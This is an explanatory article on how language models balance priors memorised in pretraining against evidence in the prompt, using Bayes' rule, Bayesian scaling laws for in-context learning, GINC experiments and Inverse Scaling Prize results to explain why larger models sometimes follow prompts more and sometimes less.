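# Memorised priors versus evidence in the prompt: a Bayesian account of how language models change with size

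## What does a language model know before it reads the prompt, and what can the prompt change?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT write by repeatedly picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. Apart from chance, the output depends on training, which the developer finishes before anyone uses the model, and on the prompt, the text that a user or an application supplies. Training and the prompt usually favour the same answer. When they conflict, larger models stay closer to what training favours on some tasks, while on others their output follows the prompt more closely. A Bayesian account treats both patterns as the same competition between the influence of training and that of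 the prompt, governed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

### Training and prompting

Current language models are neural networks. Each has a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, most of which are weights, the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, divides the making of such a model into stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses the most computation and produces a base model. The developer runs the network over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, and after each batch adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next a little more probable.

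This procedure lowers the loss, which is the average over the text of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. With logarithms to base 2, the loss on a token is 1 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 6.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred.

Two abilities lower a language model's pretraining loss. One is memorising strings. "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" appears often on the web, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on "fonder" after the first five words has almost no loss on that word. The other is using what came earlier in the same document. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) gives an example of the kind that the LAMBADA benchmark uses to test this. After a few sentences about Helen and a Miss Mabel, somebody replies "Not going to happen", and the model has to supply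 the speaker's name. Memorised phrases can't provide the answer, "Helen", so the model has to use the preceding sentences. Pretraining rewards both memory and the use of context, so we might expect a better predictor to have more of both.

A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but the prompt can still change its output a great deal. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, called this in-context learning. The user writes an instruction in plain language, a few worked examples, or both, and the model carries out the task on a new input. Each worked input-output example is an exemplar. A prompt with an instruction and no exemplars is "zero-shot", a prompt with one exemplar is "one-shot", and a prompt with more than one is "few-shot". The paper's few-shot prompts typically had 10 to 100 exemplars,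 as many as would fit.

Researchers have long disputed whether models really learn from the examples in a prompt. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model picks up a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in pretraining. Bayesian accounts lean towards recognition, since in their simplest form the examples only shift probability among tasks already available from pretraining. Either way, when Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the advantage of few-shot over zero-shot prompts often widened as the models grew. That evidence favours using the largest available model for an unusual task.

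Given the line "Translate this sentence into French", a base model may well continue with the next line of a language exercise, as if the prompt came from one. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model further on a collection of tasks phrased as instructions, with exemplars in some of the training inputs (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*). This training changes the weights, so it can change both what a model favours before it gets any prompt and how much a prompt moves it. Researchers who mix base models with tuned ones in a study of size therefore risk attributing the effects of tuning to size.

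### Three ways of being larger

Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training text, or compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training (usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP). Loss falls smoothly and predictably as any of these grows. Developers tend to increase all three together, which is probably why so many writers on the subject refer only to "larger models".

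The studies behind the Bayesian account measure model size in different ways. McKenzie and colleagues use training compute, so a larger model is one trained with more compute, whether the extra went into parameters or data. They warn that comparing families of models on this measure can mislead, because each family has its own ratio of parameters to text. Lu and colleagues rely in part on Google's PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and the same training data, so differences between them come from the parameters (and the compute that more parameters require). McKenzie and colleagues also had access to a series of snapshots that Anthropic took of a model with a fixed number of parameters, after between 33.6 million and 400 billion tokens of training.

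Parameter count, training tokens and compute can give very different comparisons of the same two models. *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on conflicts between stored facts and prompts, including models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and from Pythia, a suite that the research group EleutherAI built for this kind of experiment. Every Pythia model was trained on 300 billion tokens, and every Qwen3 model reportedly on 36 trillion. The largest Pythia has 12 billion parameters, twenty times as many as the smallest Qwen3, which has 0.6 billion, but the Qwen3 model was trained on 120 times as much text. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the Qwen3 model used about six times as much.

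On factual questions with nothing misleading in the prompt, the big Pythia model gave the right answer 53% of the time and the base version of the small Qwen3 model 28%. In this pair, the model with more parameters knew more facts, even though the other was trained on more text and with more compute. One pair proves little, because the two families also differ in design and in the mixture of their training text. Still, the result shows that "memory grows with scale" is incomplete unless it specifies whether scale means parameters, training text or compute.

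### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of A against B are the probability of A divided by the probability of B. Bayes' rule takes a simple form when written in odds, which the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives in words and which in symbols, with E for the new observation, is:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The term on the far right is the prior odds, the odds before the observation, and the term on the left is the posterior odds, the odds after it. The middle term, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable the observation is if A is true than if B is.

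*Bayes' rule*, a page on the mathematical explanation website Arbital, gives an everyday example. Andrew and Betty are a couple, and one of them will collect you from the airport. You have no idea which, so the prior odds are 1:1. Andrew is twice as likely as Betty to take the blue car, Betty is four times as likely to honk, and Betty is twice as likely to be there already when you land. You find a blue car waiting, and its driver honks. The likelihood ratios for Betty against Andrew are 1:2 for the blue car, 4:1 for the honk and 2:1 for the car already being there. Multiplying the prior odds by these ratios gives 8:2, or 4:1, which is an 80% chance that the driver is Betty.

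If Andrew instead nearly always does the airport run, so that the odds were 16:1 against Betty before you saw anything, the blue car, the waiting and the honking still favour Betty by a factor of four. The posterior odds for Betty are now 4:16, a 20% chance, so the evidence that settled the matter in the earlier case doesn't overturn the prior here.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base 2, the first case starts at 0 and the observations contribute −1, +2 and +1, for a total of +2. The second case starts at −4 and ends at −2. You can add the contributions like this only if the observations are independent once you know who is driving. Zero marks even odds, and whether you get past it depends on how far below zero you start and how far each observation moves you. These two quantities can vary separately.

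For a language model, let A be the answer that the prompt calls for (the context answer) and B the answer that pretraining favours (the prior answer). The prior odds are the model's odds of A against B before it sees the relevant evidence, which may be an instruction, a stated fact or a set of exemplars. The posterior odds are its odds once the prompt contains that evidence. An experimenter can estimate both by running the model with and without the evidence and reading off the probabilities of A and B.

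A network can do this without having Bayes' rule written into it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, argues that if pretraining draws on many tasks, the best possible predictor for that training behaves as Bayesian inference over the tasks would. It calls this relation "amortized", meaning that the network does the work of inference once, during training, and afterwards reuses the result without any explicit calculation.

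### Two prompts and two trends

Suppose a prompt asks for a quotation ending in the word "heavy" and then supplies its opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The context answer is "heavy" and the prior answer is "fonder". McKenzie and colleagues collected a task made up of such prompts through a public contest to find cases where larger models do worse. On these prompts, the larger the model, the more often it prefers the familiar ending to the requested one.

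A prompt might list film reviews with their sentiment labels swapped, so that admiring reviews are marked "negative" and scathing ones "positive", and then end with a new, admiring review that has no label. Going by the examples, the label should be "negative", although in ordinary usage it would be "positive". Lu and colleagues found that small models keep labelling in the ordinary way, whereas large enough ones adopt the swap.

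The two findings seem to contradict each other, since larger models stick more closely to their priors in one and override them in the other. Both sets of results include the PaLM family, so differences between the models tested cannot fully explain this. The papers do not disagree about memory either. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models draw more strongly on what they learned in pretraining and so rely less on the prompt. Lu and colleagues also suppose that larger models may have stronger priors, which is why they find it notable that these models override them.

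The proverb prompt contains one short instruction, while the swapped-label prompt, in the standard set-up of Lu and colleagues, contains sixteen examples for each of two labels. In the terms of the airport case, that is one observation against thirty-two. Large models may start further from even odds and also move further with each observation, in which case a short prompt would favour the small model and a long one the large model. This simple Bayesian reading would explain both results without a separate explanation for each task, but two results from two different tasks cannot establish it. The tasks differ in many ways besides the number of observations, and an account with two adjustable quantities can fit many pairs of results after the fact.

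### Three things called a prior

The literature uses "prior" for at least three things, and a theory that explains one does not necessarily explain the others.

In the theoretical work, the prior is usually a distribution over tasks. Before any exemplar appears, some tasks are more probable than others because they were more common in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that this distribution determines what a model can infer from a few exemplars. In the swapped-label case, pretraining text contains many admiring reviews marked as positive and very few marked as negative, so "label the sentiment" starts with a much higher probability than "label the sentiment and swap the words". *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) expresses the same kind of comparison as the odds between a concept and its complement, and tracks those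 odds as the prompt gets longer.

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations* (2026) notes that Bayesian accounts take the prior from pretraining, but that a few recent papers, including itself, put prior information in the prompt. It cites an experiment in which researchers told language models how a coin was biased and also showed them a run of flips. One could reasonably call the stated bias a prior and the flips evidence, but for comparing models of different sizes, it is cleaner to count everything in the prompt as evidence and keep "prior" for what training has fixed. The formula in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) does this, treating the instruction and the exemplars as evidence, with a separate term for how probable each task was beforehand.

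McKenzie and colleagues use "strong prior" for something closer to the surface of the text, a preference for likely sequences of words. The proverb is one example. Another is a prompt that asks for an exact copy of a sentence containing a deliberate misspelling, where the model tends towards the correct spelling. This preference need not involve a rival task, at least on the face of it. One can redescribe the situation as a contest between "continue as this text usually continues" and "do what the instruction asks", and then the odds form applies as before. But that redescription has to be defended, and it is less natural here than for sentiment labels.

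The remaining sense of "prior" is a stored fact. Following earlier work by Yu and others, Fouilhé and colleagues tell a model in the prompt that the capital of Poland is London, then ask it for the capital of Poland. Here the prior answer is Warsaw, and its strength depends on whether and how firmly the network has stored that fact. These senses can be hard to tell apart. One of the contest tasks redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, and the pull towards 3 could come from a stored fact or a habit of wording.

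A model may also have no prior answer to a factual question. A small model that repeats a false statement from the prompt may look responsive to evidence when it has no other answer to give. Fouilhé and colleagues checked for this by first asking each model the question without the false statement. The GPT-2 models, and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, could not name the author of any book in the test, so when one of them gives the author named in the prompt, it has no stored answer to override.

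## How can learning from a prompt be written as Bayesian inference?

Bayes' rule compares rival hypotheses, so applying it to a prompt requires deciding what the hypotheses are. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses hidden "concepts". A concept is whatever stays constant through a document and shapes its wording, such as being a short biography. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits that paper with the first Bayesian reading of in-context learning. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) later used the same idea to derive a formula that researchers can fit to a model's answers. The formula has separate terms for the prior and for how the model uses evidence, so it should in principle show which of them changes with model size.

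### Documents with a hidden concept

Xie and colleagues analyse a setting in which a concept θ is drawn with probability p(θ) and then generates a document token by token. Each concept is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each state it visits. The concept sets the probabilities of the moves. In their example, Wikipedia biographies tend to go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. A language model can predict later sentences better if it has inferred from the earlier ones that the document is a biography. Pretraining therefore rewards inferring the concept, although nobody labels it.

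Their sample prompt consists of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". No ordinary biography looks like this, since the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" would be very unlikely in one. But each line on its own fits the biography concept well, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. In symbols:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

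The model's prediction is an average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by the concept's posterior probability. The examples in the prompt change these probabilities. Once one concept has nearly all the probability, the model performs the task as though it had just learned it.

Xie and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, this inference converges to the best possible prediction as the number of examples grows. After n examples, the likelihood of a wrong concept relative to the right one is exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative value, the weight of the wrong concept shrinks exponentially. The joins between examples complicate this, because an unlikely jump such as "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" can count against the right concept. The proof therefore requires that, for every wrong concept, the evidence inside an example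 outweighs the error that a join can introduce. Longer examples contain more evidence while the error from each join stays the same, so they should help, even when the extra tokens are in the input rather than the answer.

The theorem also assumes that the language model reproduces the distribution of its pretraining text exactly. Under that assumption, any two models trained on the same text would have the same prior and respond identically to the same prompt, whatever their size. So the theory by itself predicts neither of the two opposite trends in larger models. Those trends must come from the ways real networks fail to fit that distribution exactly, and we need experiments to find out what these are.

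### Tests on artificial text

Xie and colleagues built a dataset called GINC (Generative IN-Context learning) so that they could know the concepts and their prior exactly. Five hidden Markov models, in equal proportions, generated 1,000 documents totalling about 10 million tokens. The team trained transformers (the architecture of GPT-2 and GPT-3) and LSTMs (an older design) on this text. They then gave the networks prompts with up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts.

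In-context learning also depended on the concepts in the pretraining text. When all the text came from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt brought no improvement. Text with random transitions between tokens didn't produce in-context learning either, even though it contained every transition that the models would later encounter. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts that were absent from pretraining. This failure follows from Bayes' rule if the new concepts have a prior of zero, since no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

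Xie and colleagues also compared transformers of 4, 12 and 16 layers (29, 85 and 115 million parameters). With 64 examples of 10 tokens and the smallest vocabulary, these reached accuracies of 60%, 81% and 85%. The 12-layer and 16-layer models had the same pretraining loss on held-out text, so Xie and colleagues suggested that size may help in-context learning in some way that loss does not capture. The evidence for this is thin, because the 95% intervals of those two models overlap (81.2 ± 7.1 and 84.7 ± 3.4), and with the largest vocabulary the 12-layer model scored 98.4% and the 16-layer model 98.1%. The gain from 4 to 12 layers came with a large fall in loss, from 1.50 to 1.33, so it may show only that the small model had not finished learning the text. An LSTM with 28 million parameters reached 96%, higher than all three transformers, perhaps because LSTMs resemble hidden Markov models.

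### From a prior over tasks to a prediction

Arora and colleagues use "tasks" where Xie and colleagues use "concepts". Suppose there are M tasks, and task m has prior probability ρₘ. In GINC, M is 5 and each prior is 0.2. Each task also assigns a likelihood to every possible example. For now, we can treat an example as a single symbol.

Let the prompt D contain n examples, D₁ to Dₙ. If the examples are independent once we know the task, the probability of the whole prompt under a task is the product of the probabilities of its examples. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability of task m:

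$$p(T_m \mid D) = \frac{\rho_m \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(D_i \mid T_m)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \rho_j \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(D_i \mid T_j)}$$

The probability of the next example, σ, is the average of the probabilities that the tasks give it, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(\sigma \mid D) = \sum_{m} p(T_m \mid D)\; p(\sigma \mid T_m)$$

To turn this into a curve that depends only on n, Arora and colleagues assume that all the examples are identical. Write Pₘ for the probability that task m gives to the repeated example. The product over n examples becomes Pₘ to the power n, and the prediction contributes one more factor of Pₘ:

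$$p(\sigma \mid D) = \frac{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n}}$$

Real examples contain several tokens, and some are more informative than others. The practical version of the law therefore multiplies n by a coefficient K, which the authors call the efficiency of in-context learning and estimate from the data. At K = 2 each example counts as two, and at K = 0.5 two examples count as one. For a contest between the task that the exemplars demonstrate, marked +, and a rival task, marked −, the law is

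$$p(\sigma \mid D) = \frac{\rho_+ P_+^{\,Kn+1} + \rho_- P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{\,Kn} + \rho_- P_-^{\,Kn}}$$

P₊ is the probability of the exemplars' answers under the demonstrated task, and P₋ is their probability under the rival task. With flipped sentiment labels, for instance, ρ₊ is the prior of "label the sentiment and swap the words", and P₋ is the small probability of "negative" after an admiring review under ordinary labelling.

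### The crossing point

The two terms in the denominator are the unnormalised weights of the two tasks. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives the log-odds of the demonstrated task after n exemplars:

$$\log \frac{p(T_+ \mid D)}{p(T_- \mid D)} = \log \frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-} + K n \log \frac{P_+}{P_-}$$

This is the sum from the airport example, with a starting point and a contribution from each observation. Evidence use is K·log(P₊/P₋), the amount that each exemplar adds. The demonstrated task overtakes its rival when the log-odds reach zero, which happens at

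$$n^* = \frac{\log(\rho_-/\rho_+)}{K \log(P_+/P_-)}$$

Suppose the demonstrated task has a prior of 0.01 and its rival 0.99, and each exemplar's answer has a probability of 0.6 under the demonstrated task and 0.4 under the rival. At K = 1, the crossing point is ln 99 / ln 1.5 ≈ 11.3, so the demonstrated task becomes more probable than its rival at the twelfth exemplar. Halving K moves the crossing point to about 23, and doubling it to about 6. The table also gives the crossing points for a weaker and a stronger prior.

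| Prior of the demonstrated task | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 22.7 | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.001 | 34.1 | 17.0 | 8.5 |

The prior enters the calculation through its logarithm. At K = 1, cutting the prior of the demonstrated task by a factor of ten delays the crossing by just under six exemplars, whether the prior falls from 0.1 to 0.01 or from 0.01 to 0.001. Halving K delays the crossing as much as raising the odds against the demonstrated task from 99:1 to about 9,800:1. So if larger models do have stronger priors, a fairly modest improvement in how they use evidence could more than make up for those priors in a long prompt.

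In the worked case, the predicted probability of the demonstrated answer follows an S-shaped curve as exemplars are added. It rises only from 0.40 with no exemplars to 0.41 after five, so an experimenter who stopped there would see almost no change. It then reaches 0.49 after eleven, 0.51 after twelve and 0.59 after twenty, and levels off at 0.6.

The formula gives the point at which one task becomes more probable than another, whereas experiments usually measure when one answer becomes more probable than another. The two points coincide in the worked case because 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1, but they differ slightly when the probabilities don't. If the demonstrated task gives its own answers a probability below one half, the preferred answer in a two-way choice may never change, however many exemplars the prompt contains.

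### Diminishing evidence

The law adds the same amount of log-odds for every exemplar. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* drops this assumption, because earlier studies had found that models gain less and less from each further example. With b for the prior log-odds, its formula is

$$\log \text{odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad N^* = \left(-\frac{b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

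where N is the number of exemplars, γ is the strength of the evidence and α, between 0 and 1, is the rate at which its value declines. When α is 0 this is the law of Arora and colleagues, with γ equal to K·log(P₊/P₋). Otherwise the crossing point can move a long way. The worked case crosses at 11 exemplars when α is 0, but at about 25 when α is 0.25 and at about 128 when it is 0.5.

The discount comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which treats training as a Bayesian choice between two predictors, with a prior that favours the simpler one. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies a similar idea to the prompt. Its fitted model has the same crossing-point formula but gives more complex hypotheses lower priors, so a language model needs more context before it adopts a more complex structure. On that view, the "label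 and swap" task could start with a lower prior because it has an extra step, even apart from its rarity in training text.

*Belief Dynamics* includes a flipped-label test, in which the exemplars were sentences about finance, each with one of three sentiment labels whose meanings had been swapped. The fitted formula predicted the probability of the flipped label on held-out conditions with a correlation of 0.96. The conditions varied both the number of exemplars and the strength of a direct intervention on the network's internal activity, so the correlation does not test the exemplar curve alone. Flipping the labels took many more exemplars than the paper's other tasks, in which the exemplars showed how a particular character would answer yes-or-no questions. On those tasks, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters began to match the character after only a few exemplars, while smaller models often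 needed more. This fits the idea that evidence use grows with size, but a weaker prior in the larger model would also reduce the number of exemplars it needed.

### How well the law fits

Arora and colleagues trained seven GPT-2-style models on GINC text, with 1 to 16 layers and 8 to 114 million parameters. They gave every model about the same training compute, so the smallest made 80 passes over the data and the largest made 5. When they instead gave every model the same number of passes, as Xie and colleagues had done, the small models ended with much higher losses. The 1-layer and 2-layer models in the main experiment did not learn in context, and Arora and colleagues left them out of the averages.

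For each of the other models, they recorded how the probability of the correct final token changed as they added examples to the prompt, then fitted four curves to these records. In the power law, the loss on the nth example falls towards a floor as a power of n. A bounded version of it also levels off at small n, as does a logistic curve in the logarithm of n. The fourth curve is the Bayesian law. The table shows the typical error of each, as a fraction of the average probability, for models of 3 to 16 layers. The first four columns of results come from fitting the curve to the opening part of the data and testing it on the rest, and the last column comes from fitting all the data.

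| Law | First 5% | First 10% | First 20% | First 50% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| Power | 0.062 | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Bounded power | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Logistic | 0.081 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.027 |

The Bayesian law predicts best from the first 5% of the curve at every depth from 3 to 16 layers. With 10% of the curve, it keeps its lead only in the 3-layer and 4-layer models, and the plain power law does better in the deeper ones. With half the data, all four laws are about equally good. The Bayesian law's early lead is a reason to prefer it for forecasting performance on long prompts from a handful of examples. But the fits are weak evidence that the models are doing something Bayesian, because non-Bayesian curves fit equally well. For that reason, Arora and colleagues don't claim to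 have shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

Even the lead at 5% depends on simplifying the law. The full law has a separate likelihood for every pair of tasks, which gives 31 adjustable numbers for the five GINC tasks. Most of these describe how probable one task's examples would be under another task, and no observation measures them directly. The full law fitted the complete curves about as well as any, but its extrapolation error from the first 5% was 0.182, the worst of all. Arora and colleagues reduced this error to 0.049 by making many of the likelihoods equal, which left 16 numbers.

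### What the fitted prior and K do with size

Experimenters know the true prior for the GINC models, so they can check the fitted parameters in a way that isn't possible with ordinary language models. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal across the five tasks, which matches the true prior. K increased with the length of the examples, as we would expect if longer examples carry more evidence, and it increased more in the larger models. This is some support for the idea that larger models make more use of evidence, though only in models of up to 114 million parameters on artificial text.

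GINC is of little use for studying whether priors strengthen with size, though, because its pretraining text has no favoured task. A larger model that learned the text better would move closer to equal priors. A test for strengthening priors would need a version of the dataset with one common task and one rare task, and would measure how the fitted prior of the rare task changes with depth.

Arora and colleagues later created a favoured task by fine-tuning each model, which means training it further, on text from only one of the five hidden Markov models. The fitted prior stayed roughly even at first, then jumped to the favoured task once the amount of extra training passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. The likelihoods changed at about the same amount of fine-tuning at every size. If this carries over to ordinary models, the same amount of fine-tuning would alter a small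 model's prior more than a large one's, which matters for any study that compares tuned models of different sizes.

The effect of size on fine-tuning looked larger than it was when every model had the same number of training passes, because the small models had not finished pretraining. The law also fits less well the more a model is fine-tuned. For the 16-layer model, its error was 0.029 after the lightest fine-tuning and 0.113 after the heaviest, so the fitted prior is least reliable in the models whose prior has changed the most. Direct preference optimisation is another kind of fine-tuning, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. It also lowered the likelihoods, even for the favoured task, so one cannot assume that fine-tuning changes only a model's prior.

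The same paper applies the law to seven instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Two of its tests use ordinary benchmarks. In CREAK, the model judges whether a statement about some person or thing is true, and in LogiQA it answers multiple-choice questions about the logic of a short passage. The researchers filled each model's context window with examples but discarded the last tenth because many models deteriorated there. On CREAK the error of the Bayesian fit shrank with size in the Llama models, from 0.060 at 1 billion parameters to 0.057 at 3 billion, 0.041 at 8 billion and 0.032 at 405 billion. On LogiQA the errors at the same sizes were 0.074, 0.106, 0.128 and 0.115. These errors measure how closely the curve follows the model, not how much the model learns from examples. For real models the paper lists fitted values of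 K only at 8 billion parameters, so its benchmark results cannot show whether K grows with size.

*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) treats size more directly, with a formula that predicts performance from training compute and context length and has no prior term. The formula fits the results of 12 Llama 2 models well on arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation. The first few examples brought most of the gain, and arithmetic benefited more than the other tasks from additional ones. It isn't surprising that the formula works without a prior, since ordinary benchmarks involve hardly any conflict between the prior and the prompt, unlike tests with flipped labels or altered proverbs.

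### Examples that are neither identical nor independent

Arora and colleagues assumed identical examples to simplify the algebra. With varied examples, the average of a ratio no longer equals the ratio of the averages, so the formula is only an approximation. Taken literally, the assumption also implies that repeating one review thirty times in a prompt would move the log-odds as far as thirty different reviews, although a sensible learner would treat the copies as little more than one observation. Fitting averages over many prompts largely hides these problems, and the other three laws in the comparison also describe average behaviour.

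If the examples are independent given the task, their probabilities multiply, so shuffling them should change nothing. Xie and colleagues tested a 4-layer GINC model on all 24 orderings of each of ten sets of four examples. Accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orderings of the same set, and they note that earlier researchers had seen similar swings in GPT-3. A Bayesian learner can be sensitive to order if its model of the text includes sequential structure, as GINC's hidden Markov models do, but the law of Arora and colleagues leaves this out.

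When the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's current prediction must also equal the average of its later predictions over the examples it expects to see. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on obtaining priors from language models, cites evidence that language models violate it.

Assuming a constant K could also make two studies disagree about its value because one used longer prompts. If each exemplar adds less evidence than the one before, a fit to short prompts will give a larger K than a fit to long prompts on the same model and task. Some of this decline may come from treating all rival tasks as one. Suppose a prompt of flipped labels has several rivals, such as ordinary labelling, random labelling and always writing "negative". The early exemplars rule out the worst rivals and leave those that predict the exemplars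 best, so the average P₋ rises as the prompt grows and each new exemplar separates the tasks less. An exact Bayesian learner with many rivals would show diminishing evidence for this reason alone.

### Tasks that pretraining did not supply

The law assumes a fixed list of tasks, so a model can never infer a task that is missing from the list. The failure of the GINC models on unseen concepts is consistent with this, but those models are tiny and their training data contain only five concepts. A large model trained on web text may be able to combine parts of tasks it has seen separately. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model whose pretraining data contain only some pairings of content and form could generalise to new pairings by learning reusable operations such as copying or reordering.

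Flipped labels illustrate why this matters to the Bayesian account. Few documents contain reviews with swapped labels, but many contain sentiment judgements and many substitute one word for another. If a large model can combine the two and a small one can't, the small model's prior for the flipped task is effectively zero, and it would ignore the labels however long the prompt. A small model with a low but positive prior, or with a low K, would eventually follow the flipped labels as the prompt grew. We can tell these cases apart by lengthening the prompt, as long as the context window is large enough and the model still uses long prompts reliably.

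### Telling a strong prior from weak evidence use

The crossing point depends on a fraction, so a crossing at 11 exemplars could come from a prior of 0.01 and K = 1, or from a prior of 0.1 and K ≈ 0.48. An experiment can't distinguish these cases if it finds only where a model switches or tests only one number of exemplars. In log-odds the two cases are straight lines with different intercepts and slopes that meet at zero, so the whole curve can distinguish them, but only weakly. With the likelihoods of the worked case, 0.6 and 0.4, the two models' predicted answers never differ by more than about three percentage points at any prompt length. More decisive exemplars would separate the curves further, but they would also bring the crossing down to one or two exemplars and leave only a few points to measure.

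The opening part of the curve is especially uninformative about the prior. Write a for the prior log-odds of the demonstrated task and b for K·log(P₊/P₋). While the demonstrated task is still improbable, the law is approximately

$$p(\sigma \mid D) \approx P_- + (P_+ - P_-)\, e^{a}\, e^{bn}$$

The data here determine the product (P₊ − P₋)·eᵃ but not its separate factors, so a low prior with a high final plateau looks the same as a higher prior with a low plateau. The data also determine b, but K is b divided by log(P₊/P₋), and P₊ can be measured only at the plateau. Estimating the prior and K separately therefore requires following the curve until it flattens.

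Even then, K can mislead when read alone. On CREAK, Arora and colleagues obtained K = 0.40 for the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and K = 0.22 for the instruction-tuned version. The base model learned to do little better than toss a coin, with a fitted P₊ of 0.53 against 0.89 for the tuned model, even though K alone suggests that it uses examples almost twice as efficiently. If the rival task gave every correct answer a probability of one half in both cases (an assumption, since Arora and colleagues don't list that figure), each example would move the tuned model's log-odds about six times as far as the base model's. Models are therefore better compared on evidence use as a whole, K·log(P₊/P₋).

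Even on GINC, the fit does not fully separate the prior from the other parameters. The true prior of each task is 0.2 whatever the length of the examples, but the fitted priors came closer to equality as the examples got longer. Part of the fitted differences between priors must therefore come from something else, perhaps from how little the model can extract from short examples.

One remedy is to measure the prior separately, before any evidence arrives. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, record a model's probabilities for the possible answers to a question, then show it a proposed answer and record them again. Their equation puts a weight on the prior:

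$$\text{final log-odds} = w \times \text{prior log-odds} + \text{shift from the evidence}$$

Bayes' rule requires w to be 1, but on arithmetic questions they measured 0.20 to 0.65 in nine models. In the worked case, a weight of 0.5 on the prior would cut the crossing point from 11.3 exemplars to 5.7, exactly as doubling K would. Fitting the law of Arora and colleagues to that model would therefore suggest either a weak prior or efficient learning, although the model has a strong prior and discounts it. The measurements of w used a proposed answer as evidence, not a list of exemplars, so the weight may well differ for exemplars. For coin flips, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) attributes most departures from Bayes' rule to badly calibrated priors and finds the updating broadly sound.

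The other remedy is to control the prior. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, point out that a model's output shows only the combined effect of prior and likelihood, and that training fixes the prior in the weights. They trained small GPT-2 models to read 20 datasets that share a prior, then a new dataset from the same source. Changing the 20 datasets changes the prior the model applies to the new one, without changing its weights. On linear regression, where they could calculate the exact answer, the models' predictions were almost the same as those of a Bayesian calculation with the same information. However, these models were trained for this purpose on small numerical problems. An experimenter can't set the prior of a finished language model, and has to measure it with an uninformative prompt, then add exemplars until the answers stop changing, for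 every model size compared.

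## Which tasks get worse with size because the model has memorised a stronger answer?

The best-known evidence that memorised answers get stronger with size comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, the public contest that produced the altered-proverb prompts. McKenzie and colleagues published its results in 2023. The contest did not measure priors and evidence use separately, and its scores do not describe current systems because the models date from 2023 or earlier.

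### The contest and its scoring

The organisers received 50 entries in the first round and 49 in the second. Each entry consisted of at least 300 prompts with their correct answers, an argument for the task's importance, and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored on it. To check that declines were not specific to GPT-3, the organisers also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Eleven entries won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, partly because many entries that showed inverse scaling did not show that the failure mattered in practice.

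The smallest model in the contest, from Anthropic, had 1.6 million parameters and used about 4 × 10¹⁸ training operations. The model with the most training compute, DeepMind's Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and used about 5 × 10²³ operations. Most were base models.

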